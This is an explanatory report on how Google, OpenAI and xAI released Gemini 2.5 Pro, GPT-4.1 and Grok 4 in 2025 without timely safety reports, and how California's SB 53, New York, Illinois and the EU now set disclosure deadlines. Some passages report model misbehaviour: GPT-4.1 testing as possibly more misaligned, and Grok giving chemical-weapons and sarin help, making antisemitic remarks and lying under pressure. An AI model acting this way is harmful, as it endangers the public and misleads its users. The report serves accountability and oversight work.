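Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and advertised that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a briefing from a group that campaigns to halt advanced AI development, notes that anyone could use the model for free from that day. Google published nothing about safety tests.

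On 2 April a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn were still waiting for it a week later. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no card because it was an "experimental" release. According to TIME's summary of Doshi's account, Google releases such models in a limited way, improves them using feedback, and publishes a card at the production launch, covering tests it has already done.

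Days before Doshi spoke, Google had rolled the model out to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, and had written on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". OpenAI had published a system card for o1-preview in September 2024, so a company can document a model it labels a preview.

Google's own documents weaken the defence further. On 16 April, it published a card for a model it was by then calling "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview". In a footnote to the 9 May version of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card*, Google explains that it now calls this model "Experimental (03-25)", after the date of the March release. Google had therefore published a card, under a new label, for the same model it had treated as too experimental for one on 3 April.

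A better argument for waiting is that a preview model may soon change and leave its card out of date, but Google dealt with this easily when it released a new version on 6 May. It added a column to its results tables and repeated some of the tests.

Google also defended the release by saying it had tested the model beforehand. Its statement to Fortune cited "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations". According to the model card, development evaluations track a model's progress during training, and assurance evaluations are standard safety checks by staff outside the development team. The statement did not mention tests for dangerous capabilities, which Google lists separately under its safety framework.

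Google may not have thought it needed to finish testing Gemini 2.5 for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. Its framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards, and much lower "alert thresholds". If one model stays below an alert threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next regular round of tests will stay below the critical level. Google wrote in the card that tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical level. It does not give the dates of the Gemini 2.5 tests, so it may have finished them before the release.

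*Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, as saying that the late and sparse card suggested Google "hadn't finished its safety testing before releasing its most powerful model". Bankston also offered a second possible explanation, closer to Doshi's account, that Google had finished testing but had a new policy of withholding results until a model reached all its users.

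The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) was six pages long by Fortune's count and eight by TIME's, with only a brief section on safety. In it, Google said a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". Bankston called the card "meager" and saw in it "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". Gülen (2025) noted in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* that the gaps made it hard to assess the model's risks.

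Twelve days later Google added a 17-page section with the missing results. The model reached none of the critical levels, but it did reach the alert threshold for one cybersecurity level, which covers how much a model could help attackers. In one set of hacking exercises it solved 75 of 76 easy tasks, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. Google wrote that models might reach the critical level "in the foreseeable future", and that it was putting a response plan in place, with more frequent testing.

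Google published this result, the kind outsiders look for in a safety report, 34 days after people began using the model. The delay probably harmed nobody directly, but it gave security specialists a month less notice that hacking ability was rising.

A longer technical report on the Gemini 2.5 series followed in June. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025), for a sibling model, referred readers to it on 26 June. Google had said it would write one such report per model family. Bankston worried that this could leave specialised versions undocumented, such as those tuned for coding or cybersecurity, even though tuning can markedly change a model's behaviour.

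### Llama 4 and GPT-4.1

Meta released Llama 4 in early April 2025. Unlike in the other cases, the report came out with almost no delay, but it was short and gave the public very little information. Nolan and Kahn wrote on 9 April that critics had already faulted it for its lack of length and detail, and a week later judged it similar in both respects to Google's first Gemini card.

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions on 14 April, offering all three only to developers through its API. Developers had already been using GPT-4.1 without knowing what it was. Willison reported that it had been available for the previous two weeks under the codename Quasar on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

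OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, gives detailed performance results for coding, mathematics, long documents and images. It also lists the 23 coding problems that OpenAI left out because they would not run on its systems. It has no comparable account of safety tests. The day after the launch, TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* quoted OpenAI spokesperson Shaokyi Amdo, who said the company would not write a system card for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model".

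Whether GPT-4.1 was a frontier model depends on the task. OpenAI's announcement compares it with the company's other models as follows.

| Model | Real software problems solved | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.6% | 48.1% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 33.2% | 13.1% | 46.0% |
| GPT-4.5 | 38.0% | 36.7% | 69.5% |
| o1 (high) | 41.0% | 74.3% | 75.7% |
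| o3-mini (high) | 49.3% | 87.3% | 77.2% |

At launch, GPT-4.1 was better at fixing software than any other OpenAI model in the comparison, but well behind the reasoning models in mathematics and science. OpenAI's description of it was therefore debatable that day, but became fair two days later, when OpenAI released o3. According to the comparison in Google's model card, o3 solved 69.1% of the software problems.

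The defence is also consistent with the White House pledge, which covered only models more powerful overall than the best existing ones. It is less convincing as a reason for not telling customers about safety, because OpenAI was recommending GPT-4.1 for building agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and planned to withdraw GPT-4.5 from the API in its favour. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the policy group Secure AI Project, told TechCrunch that the improved performance made a safety report all the more important, since more sophisticated models could pose higher risks.

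GPT-4.1 also outperformed GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated Medium for persuasion. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that nobody outside the company could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed a threshold. A system card might not have settled that question for persuasion, because in the same week OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of risks it would assess before release.

On 14 May OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for paying subscribers and, as VentureBeat reported, made the smaller GPT-4.1 mini the default in place of GPT-4o mini, including for free users. OpenAI maintained its position. According to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*, its head of safety systems acknowledged that GPT-4.1 raised substantial safety considerations but said they were different from those of frontier models. OpenAI retired GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, along with GPT-4o.

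### What testers found in GPT-4.1

Two outside teams examined GPT-4.1 after its release, one led by Owain Evans, a researcher at Oxford University, and the other at SplxAI, a startup that tests AI systems for weaknesses. According to the encyclopedia article *GPT 4.1*, each independently found evidence that the model could be more misaligned than GPT-4o, meaning more inclined to act against what its developers or users intend. The article gives no rates for either team, so the size of any difference is unclear.

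A system card might not have revealed this. OpenAI's deep research card, published two months earlier, lists prompt injection, disallowed content, privacy, running code, bias and hallucination as the risks the company addressed. A model could do well on tests for all of these and still be misaligned in the way Evans's team suspected. A card could also have missed the problem for lack of a suitable test, as happened with sycophancy that same month.

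A card would very probably have shown a different weakness. In scores that OpenAI published on 14 May, GPT-4.1 got 0.23 out of 1 on StrongReject, behind GPT-4o mini and o3. StrongReject is an academic test of "jailbreaks", prompts that try to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. OpenAI had reported StrongReject results for deep research, so it would presumably have included them in a GPT-4.1 card. Developers would then have known at launch, rather than 30 days later, that they might need extra filters.

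GPT-4.1's 0.23 may not be comparable with the 0.89 that the deep research card gives for GPT-4o, because OpenAI has scored the test in two ways, once over all the jailbreaks and once over only the most effective tenth. GPT-4.1 did well on other tests, scoring 0.96 on jailbreaks written by people and 0.99 on ordinary harmful requests, though only 0.86 on a harder set. A launch-day card would have shown mixed results rather than scandalous ones, which makes OpenAI's decision not to write one harder to understand.

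### Grok 4

xAI launched Grok 4 on the evening of 9 July 2025 with an hour-long video. Musk described the model as "better than Ph.D. level". Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) noticed that nobody in the video mentioned what had happened the day before, when the existing Grok chatbot had made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the architecture, training methods and training data among the things that xAI left undisclosed.

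xAI gave no reason for the missing Grok 4 safety report. In *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, Nolan (2025) reported on 17 July that the company's representatives did not answer when Fortune asked whether a system card existed or would be published. Nolan added that xAI had not published safety tests for earlier versions of Grok either. The company had signed the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones.

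Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible". Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible”* quotes posts in which Barak complained that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, and that it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called xAI's launch without documentation "reckless". He conceded that Google and OpenAI had problems of their own, but argued that they at least assessed safety before deployment and recorded their findings.

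Both critics worked for competitors, as Barak acknowledged, and Barak's own employer had declined to write a card for GPT-4.1 three months earlier. Their claims therefore needed checking. The claim that xAI had published nothing was correct and easy to check. Marks's suggestion that the company had not tested the model was less certain. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, called it false and said on X that xAI had run "dangerous capability evals". He gave no results and did not address the accusation that xAI had told the public nothing.

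#### The August model card

xAI published its first model card on 20 August. The most striking results in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) concern biology. On a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, Grok 4 answered 60% of the questions correctly through the API and 71% in the consumer version. Human experts averaged 22.1%. On a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, it scored 47% and 44%, against 38.4% for experts. xAI called biology "the area of highest concern" and installed filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons. It considered hacking less worrying, because outside tests had placed Grok 4 below the level of a human professional.

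The card also reports that Grok 4 refused almost all harmful requests, even when testers used jailbreaks. It did worse on harmful tasks with multiple steps, complying with 14% of them. On a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, it lied in 43% of cases.

The capability results probably also apply to the July version of Grok 4, because xAI switched off the safeguards for those tests and a model's knowledge does not depend on its filters. The refusal results show, at best, how Grok 4 behaved in late August, not during the 42 days when it had no card. xAI wrote that they covered the versions "now available to our customers", and it credited much of the good behaviour to instructions in the system prompt.

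There is evidence that the July version was much less safe. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, states that the model had "no meaningful safety guardrails" when it came out. Its writer also found that after xAI had published the card, Grok 4 still complied with a plain request for a way to make sarin, a nerve agent, though it refused about a week later. The writer suspected that xAI's test questions were unrealistic, perhaps because they always stated an intention to do harm. One person's informal tests can't establish a refusal rate, but compliance with such a plain request is hard to reconcile with a model that supposedly refused nearly everything.

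The missing report therefore mattered most for Grok 4. The model had expert-level knowledge of virology and, by several accounts, weak safeguards, and it was available to the public for six weeks before xAI disclosed either the knowledge or the filters. The late results for the other models were largely reassuring.

xAI also changed the card without notice. The first version attributed the outside hacking tests to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. According to AI Lab Watch, that attribution disappeared on 21 or 22 August, while the card continued to give 20 August as its last update. xAI kept the claim about the tests but no longer identified who had done them. It has not explained why.

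### The UK lawmakers' letter

On 29 August 2025 a cross-party group of 60 UK parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, of breaking the Seoul commitments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They signed PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the laboratory's chief executive. The signatories include the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron, and the number listed on the campaign's website later rose to 63.

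They demanded that Google define a model as deployed once the public can use it and publish a timeline for the safety reports on all its future models. They also demanded that Google name the government agencies and independent testers involved in each release and give the dates of their tests.

The first demand concerned the "experimental" label. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, compared Google to a car manufacturer that invites the public to report when the brakes don't work. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, had made a similar comparison in April, telling Fortune that nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and look into its safety afterwards. The comparison is a little unfair, since Google had done some safety testing before release. It better describes the lack of information, because a buyer can't tell an untested car from one whose manufacturer withholds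 the test results.

The letter's case on timing is weaker than its tone suggests. The Seoul text sets no deadline for reports on individual models, and PauseAI's own briefing accuses Google of violating only "the spirit" of the promise to assess risks before deployment. The letter also says the first card appeared a month after the release, but it appeared after 22 days.

The complaint about outside testers is stronger. The Seoul signatories had promised to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders took part in assessing their models. Google did not answer when Fortune asked about this in April. Google's 28 April update mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them, and PauseAI found no names in the reports that followed.

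Google rejected the accusation. A spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". Google also told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after the release on 25 March, though most readers would take the spokesperson's statement to mean that AISI had tested the model before then. The government's testers therefore had no chance to warn Google before launch. This may not break the letter of the pledge, because the Seoul text asks companies to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate".

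Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, said the group had chosen Google mainly because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. On the evidence of 2025, xAI would have been a more deserving target, because Google published detailed results within five weeks and xAI had then only just published its first card.

OpenAI did not face a comparable campaign, but its decision to release GPT-4.1 without a system card was awkward because it had praised such cards itself. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told TechCrunch that in 2023 the company had called them "a key part" of its approach to accountability. He also acknowledged that the current norms were voluntary, so each company could decide whether and when to publish.

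### What the criticism changed

Each of the three companies published something after the complaints. In most cases it is hard to show that the complaints were the reason.

Google's first Gemini card appeared a week after Nolan and Kahn's article of 9 April. PauseAI (2025) wrote that Google had published it "under pressure". That may be right, but a spokesperson had told Fortune a week before the article that a report was on its way, and Google published the card when it moved the model from "experimental" to "preview", a step it may have planned anyway. There are two hints that the pressure helped, though neither is proof. Doshi had linked the card to the production launch, but Google published it earlier, while the model was still a preview. The first version was also thin, which would fit with its writers having to finish it in a hurry.

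OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub on 14 May, a month after the complaints about GPT-4.1. The hub is a web page with scores for several models on harmful content, jailbreaks, hallucinations and how well they follow instructions. OpenAI was supposed to update it regularly, unlike a system card, which describes a model at launch. According to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*, the company said it wanted to make the safety of its systems easier to follow over time. The hub included only "a subset" of OpenAI's results, and Engadget warned that the company both ran the tests and chose which ones to show.

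The hub filled part of the gap that critics had identified, since it included GPT-4.1, but its four topics do not include the tests for weapons or hacking that make up much of a system card. It opened on the same day that GPT-4.1 entered ChatGPT, which suggests that OpenAI expected questions about the model's safety. The sycophancy affair, which had ended less than two weeks earlier with promises of better communication, could equally have prompted the hub. OpenAI may also have been preparing it for months.

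xAI's card came five weeks after Barak and Marks complained. Here too there are other explanations. In February the company had published a draft safety framework and promised a new version within three months. It released the final framework, three months late, at about the same time as the card. The card also mentions customers in the European Union, where new duties for developers of general-purpose models had begun to apply on 2 August. xAI did keep up the practice. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), from September, states that the company evaluated that model before release, and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) followed in November. A company that had published a single card only to quiet its critics might well have stopped there.

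The clearest effect of outside pressure was a small disclosure about Gemini 2.5 Pro. For months Google had not said who tested the model. When TIME asked about the lawmakers' letter, a spokesperson named AISI and three private testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and disclosed that AISI had received the model only after release. Google gave these details in answer to a journalist's questions, so the link is hard to doubt. The disclosure partly met the letter's third demand, for one model. Google did not commit to the other two demands in its replies to TIME or to Nolan (2025), for *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

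Google has since kept a public index, Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, which lists documents for Gemini models into August 2026. It includes smaller and specialised models, which partly addresses Bankston's worry about undocumented variants. The index dates each card by its latest update rather than its first publication, so readers can't tell from it whether Google now publishes on time.

**Customers and trust.** There is little sign that any of these companies lost business over a missing report. On the day TechCrunch's article appeared, Manton Reece, an OpenAI customer, wrote that it would be wrong to overreact, but that the absence of a GPT-4.1 system card was "a little concerning". Reece valued system cards for their transparency, even if they were imperfect, but did not mention leaving OpenAI. Demand for GPT-4.1 seems to have been strong. OpenAI had planned to offer it only to developers,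 but research lead Michelle Pokrass said the company added it to ChatGPT because users had asked for it.

Grok 4 provides somewhat better evidence of damage to trust, though mostly for reasons other than its missing model card. Willison wrote that "absurd self-inflicted mistakes like this do not build developer trust", referring to the mistakes behind the antisemitic posts, and then noted that Grok 4 didn't even have a model card. The missing card made a bad impression worse, but its separate effect can't be measured.

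Microsoft, which sells access to other developers' models through its Azure cloud service, had the resources to run its own safety tests on Grok 4 and find out what xAI had not published in July. It then put the model on sale with a warning. Its listing, *Grok 4*, says the model proved "less aligned" than others Microsoft had evaluated and sold directly through Azure, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests.

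## Laws that set a publication deadline, 2025 and 2026

No US law required xAI to publish a safety report when it released Grok 4 in July 2025. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), California Governor Gavin Newsom signed such a law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026. In its opening findings, legislators wrote that some developers' voluntary reporting was neither consistent nor sufficient. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that apply from January 2027. Under the European Union's rules, by contrast, the main report goes to a regulator and the public may see only a summary.

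### Who must publish in California

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that has trained or started training such a model is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

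Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model, or an existing one that it has "substantially modified". The White House, G7 and Seoul pledges set no such deadline. The deadline applies to smaller frontier developers too, but only large ones face the law's civil penalty for missing it.

To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A model counts as deployed even if the company calls it experimental, sells it only to premium subscribers or offers it only through an API. The launches of deep research and GPT-4.1 would both have counted as deployments.

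The one exception is for access given primarily to develop or evaluate the model. A company might claim this exception for a preview release. Google, for example, said it released experimental models partly to collect feedback. The claim would be reasonable for a few dozen outside testers, but hard to defend for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had rolled out to all its free users. The codenamed release of GPT-4.1 on OpenRouter is harder to classify, because OpenAI presumably wanted feedback but developers could also use the model for ordinary work.

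SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer must explain in its safety framework (a "frontier AI framework" in the law) how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. Companies therefore write their own test for updates like OpenAI's to GPT-4o, and for the stronger "Pro" variants sold alongside a main model. A change that makes a chatbot more flattering, or cuts its thinking time, probably wouldn't require a new report under most frameworks, because they deal with catastrophic risks. The law is much better suited to dealing with missing launch reports than with unexplained updates.

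### What the report must contain

The basic report that every frontier developer must publish can fit in a paragraph. It gives the developer's website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. A system card or model card that includes this information is enough.

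"Catastrophic risk" here means only a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Developers don't have to report on bias, privacy, hallucination or sycophancy. OpenAI could still have withheld GPT-4.1's poor score on the StrongReject jailbreak test, unless the test was part of a catastrophic-risk assessment.

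SB 53 also doesn't set a standard for the tests. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, calls the approach "very light-touch" and says developers need only describe whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

SB 53 requires only summaries of results, which gives companies a lot of discretion over how much to publish. OpenAI's GPT-4o announcement gave risk ratings and mentioned outside testers. If SB 53 had applied, OpenAI could have argued that a slightly longer announcement met the deadline, even though it published the evidence behind the ratings almost three months later. Google and xAI could not have argued this for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, because they published no results at launch.

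A developer may remove information when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of information removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This is stricter than the voluntary pledges, which let companies omit information without saying so. However, a company can avoid having to redact anything by writing a vague summary.

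SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. A company that announced it had "completed" tests it was still running could therefore face more legal trouble than one that said nothing about them until its report was due.

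Developers often use a model internally before they release it, and may never release it. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, so the public may learn nothing about a powerful model until its developer releases it.

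### What legislators removed

SB 53 is the successor to SB 1047, a much broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. It was itself tougher until September 2025. An outline of the August draft by Stanford Law School (2025) includes independent audits and published assessments of internal use. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, amendments dated 5 September:

- dropped the independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
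- cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million;
- made the assessments of internal use confidential;
- raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million;
- excluded models below the computing threshold;
- took away the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

The amendments kept the deadline for the transparency report. But without audits, California has no routine way to check whether what a company publishes on launch day is accurate or complete. It has to rely on employees to report violations. The law protects those employees from retaliation, but the amendments removed that protection for contractors.

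Anthropic supported the bill. In a letter reproduced in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the full Assembly, it argued that without the bill, companies might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes under competitive pressure. The launches without safety reports earlier that year partly support this argument. The bill also required less change from Anthropic than from some rivals, because Anthropic already published system cards.

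Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They also asked that companies have at least 60 days to correct a violation, but did not get that change. Google's dangerous-capability results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's card for Grok 4 both came out within 60 days of launch, so with that grace period both companies could have missed a deadline to publish at launch without being fined.

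The maximum fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that can be fined, so the complaint about its size is not very persuasive. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The law also doesn't make each day of delay a separate violation, so the cap may be the same for a report that is one day late and one that is six months late.

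### The New York and Illinois laws

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025. She had already agreed with legislators to amend it to bring it closer to California's law, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

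The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces the original law entirely. Its computing threshold, deadline and list of report contents are the same as California's. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, as in California, but it rises to $3 million for later violations.

New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. Large developers must send the office a statement listing their addresses, owners and contacts, or pay $1,000 a day. The office may write rules and can consider requiring companies to publish more than the law lists, so New York could eventually ask for fuller reports without passing another law. California has no equivalent power.

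Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) calls it the first US state AI law to require independent audits. The act has the same publication deadline as California's law and the same fines as New York's. It also requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable, which should make it easier to compare companies and notice missing summaries.

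Starting in 2028, an auditor will check each year whether a large developer complies with the whole section of the law that contains the transparency report requirement, including the deadline. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. An auditor with access to unredacted documents could find problems that outsiders can't, such as a system card that describes an earlier checkpoint of the model. California's legislators had removed this kind of check a year before.

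John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, compared the three laws in October 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a fair defence of laws that require companies to report their tests without specifying which tests to run. But a company with poor tests can comply with such laws as easily as one with good tests, as long as it publishes on time.

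### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose AI models. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, though artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they may choose another way. According to the European Commission, the Code's transparency and copyright chapters are meant for all these developers. The safety and security chapter concerns only the few whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

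Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give the EU's AI Office a "Model Report" before they place a model on the market, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The report covers the model's characteristics, the company's assessment of systemic risks and the measures it took against them.

In the EU, the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) lets a company deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version at once and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. This is a sensible answer to the common excuse that long reports take time to write, because the company can launch on schedule and the regulator still gets an interim version by then.

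The Code guarantees the public much less information. Signatories need to publish a summarised version of the Model Report only if, and to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove sensitive commercial details, and a model that is about as safe as an existing one may need no public summary. The Code also does not require signatories to publish the summary by launch day.

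Under the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, signatories commit to drawing up documentation for each model and keeping it up to date. The law firm Freshfields notes that signatories are only encouraged to consider making this information public. Companies in Europe that build products on a model, unlike ordinary users, have a right to request additional information, which they should normally get within 14 days.

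The table compares the rules for a large developer with a model above the relevant threshold.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code (safety chapter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report due | By deployment | By deployment | By deployment | Before the model goes on the market |
| Who receives it | The public | The public | The public | The AI Office |
| Delay allowed | None | None | None | Up to 15 business days, with an interim report |
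| What must be public | Basic facts and risk summaries | Same as California | Same, with machine-readable summaries | A summary, where necessary |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Set by the AI Act: 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start of reporting duty | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; EU enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

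### Which duties are in force

Only one of the three state deadlines, California's, was in force in early December 2026. The EU's duties had applied to new models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply.

On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Donald Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. It directs federal agencies to challenge those that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Skadden warned that the Justice Department might challenge New York's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, described the law as in tension with the administration's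 wish for a single federal law.

An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself; that would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. SB 53 gives way wherever federal law overrides it, but it seems to have survived so far. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, November 2026) advised California on how to implement the law and described the federal government as still grappling with similar questions. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national framework without federal action. This is largely true for launch reports, because companies rarely release a chatbot one state at a time and a report on a public website serves all three laws.

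All three laws let companies follow an approved federal standard instead of certain state rules. In California and New York, this option covers only the reporting of serious safety incidents. In Illinois, it could cover the whole law, including the transparency report, if the federal standard also required independent audits.

### A report that comes 22 days late

Suppose a large frontier developer launches a new model worldwide on 1 March. The model is above every computing threshold, and the company has signed the EU Code. The company publishes nothing about safety until 23 March, a delay of 22 days, the same as for OpenAI's deep research card and Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

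| Rules | Launch on 1 March 2026 | Launch on 1 March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| California | Breach | Breach |
| New York | Not yet in force | Breach |
| Illinois | Not yet in force | Breach |
| EU Code, public summary | No breach from the delay alone | No breach from the delay alone |
| EU Code, report to the AI Office | Depends on what the AI Office received | Depends on what the AI Office received |
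| White House, G7 and Seoul pledges | No breach on a literal reading | No breach on a literal reading |

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish both the basic facts and the risk summaries by deployment. The company would therefore not comply if it published the basic facts on 1 March and the risk summaries on 23 March, even if it had finished its tests before launch. Google's first Gemini card would not have met the requirement because it left out the dangerous-capability results, so the delay under SB 53 would have been 34 days. A frontier developer with revenues below $500 million would comply by publishing only the basic facts on 1 March.

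Illinois does not require a safety framework until 2028, but its risk summaries describe assessments made under that framework. In 2027, a company without a framework could therefore argue that it had nothing to summarise. A large developer could make little use of this argument, because California already requires it to have a framework.

In Europe, whether the company missed a deadline depends on when it gave the AI Office its full Model Report, which the public may never see. If it did so before launch, it missed no deadline by publishing its public report late. If it sent an interim report at launch and the full one on 23 March, 22 days later, it missed the extended deadline of 15 business days, or three weeks, by one day. The Commission could not yet use its enforcement powers in March 2026.

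### Frontier models below the threshold

The example assumes that the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, but many leading models may not have been. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer operations than this, including some that advanced the frontier of what AI could do. He added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high.

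SB 53 counts reinforcement learning. The figure includes it, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post that cites a clarification on X from Sam McCandlish of Anthropic. The post also quotes Anthropic as saying that in many cases the models used "considerably less" than 10^26. Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and thought that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, had probably used more.

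Most of the Claude models released in 2026 are therefore not "frontier models" under California law, and Anthropic did not have to publish transparency reports for them. It could have published their system cards three months late, or never, without violating the state's deadline. The same will be true of similar models in New York and Illinois, which copied California's threshold. Anthropic has its own reasons to publish system cards, but it argued in its letter on SB 53 that companies might drop such practices under competitive pressure.

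Anthropic is still a large frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, even one model above the threshold. But the duties that come with this status, such as the framework and the summaries of internal use, apply only to its frontier models.

SB 53 may have another gap. It counts the computing power a developer uses to train a model and any earlier model it builds on, but the text does not mention computing power spent running a different model to produce training material. A developer that used a very large model to produce training material for a smaller one could argue that only the smaller model's own training counts.

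An earlier draft of SB 53 would have reduced this problem because it also covered large developers' models below the computing threshold, but legislators excluded those models in the September 2025 amendments. They wrote in the findings that they wanted to track the "very most advanced" systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The revenue test already protects small companies from most of the burden, so the computing threshold now mainly exempts large companies' efficient models.

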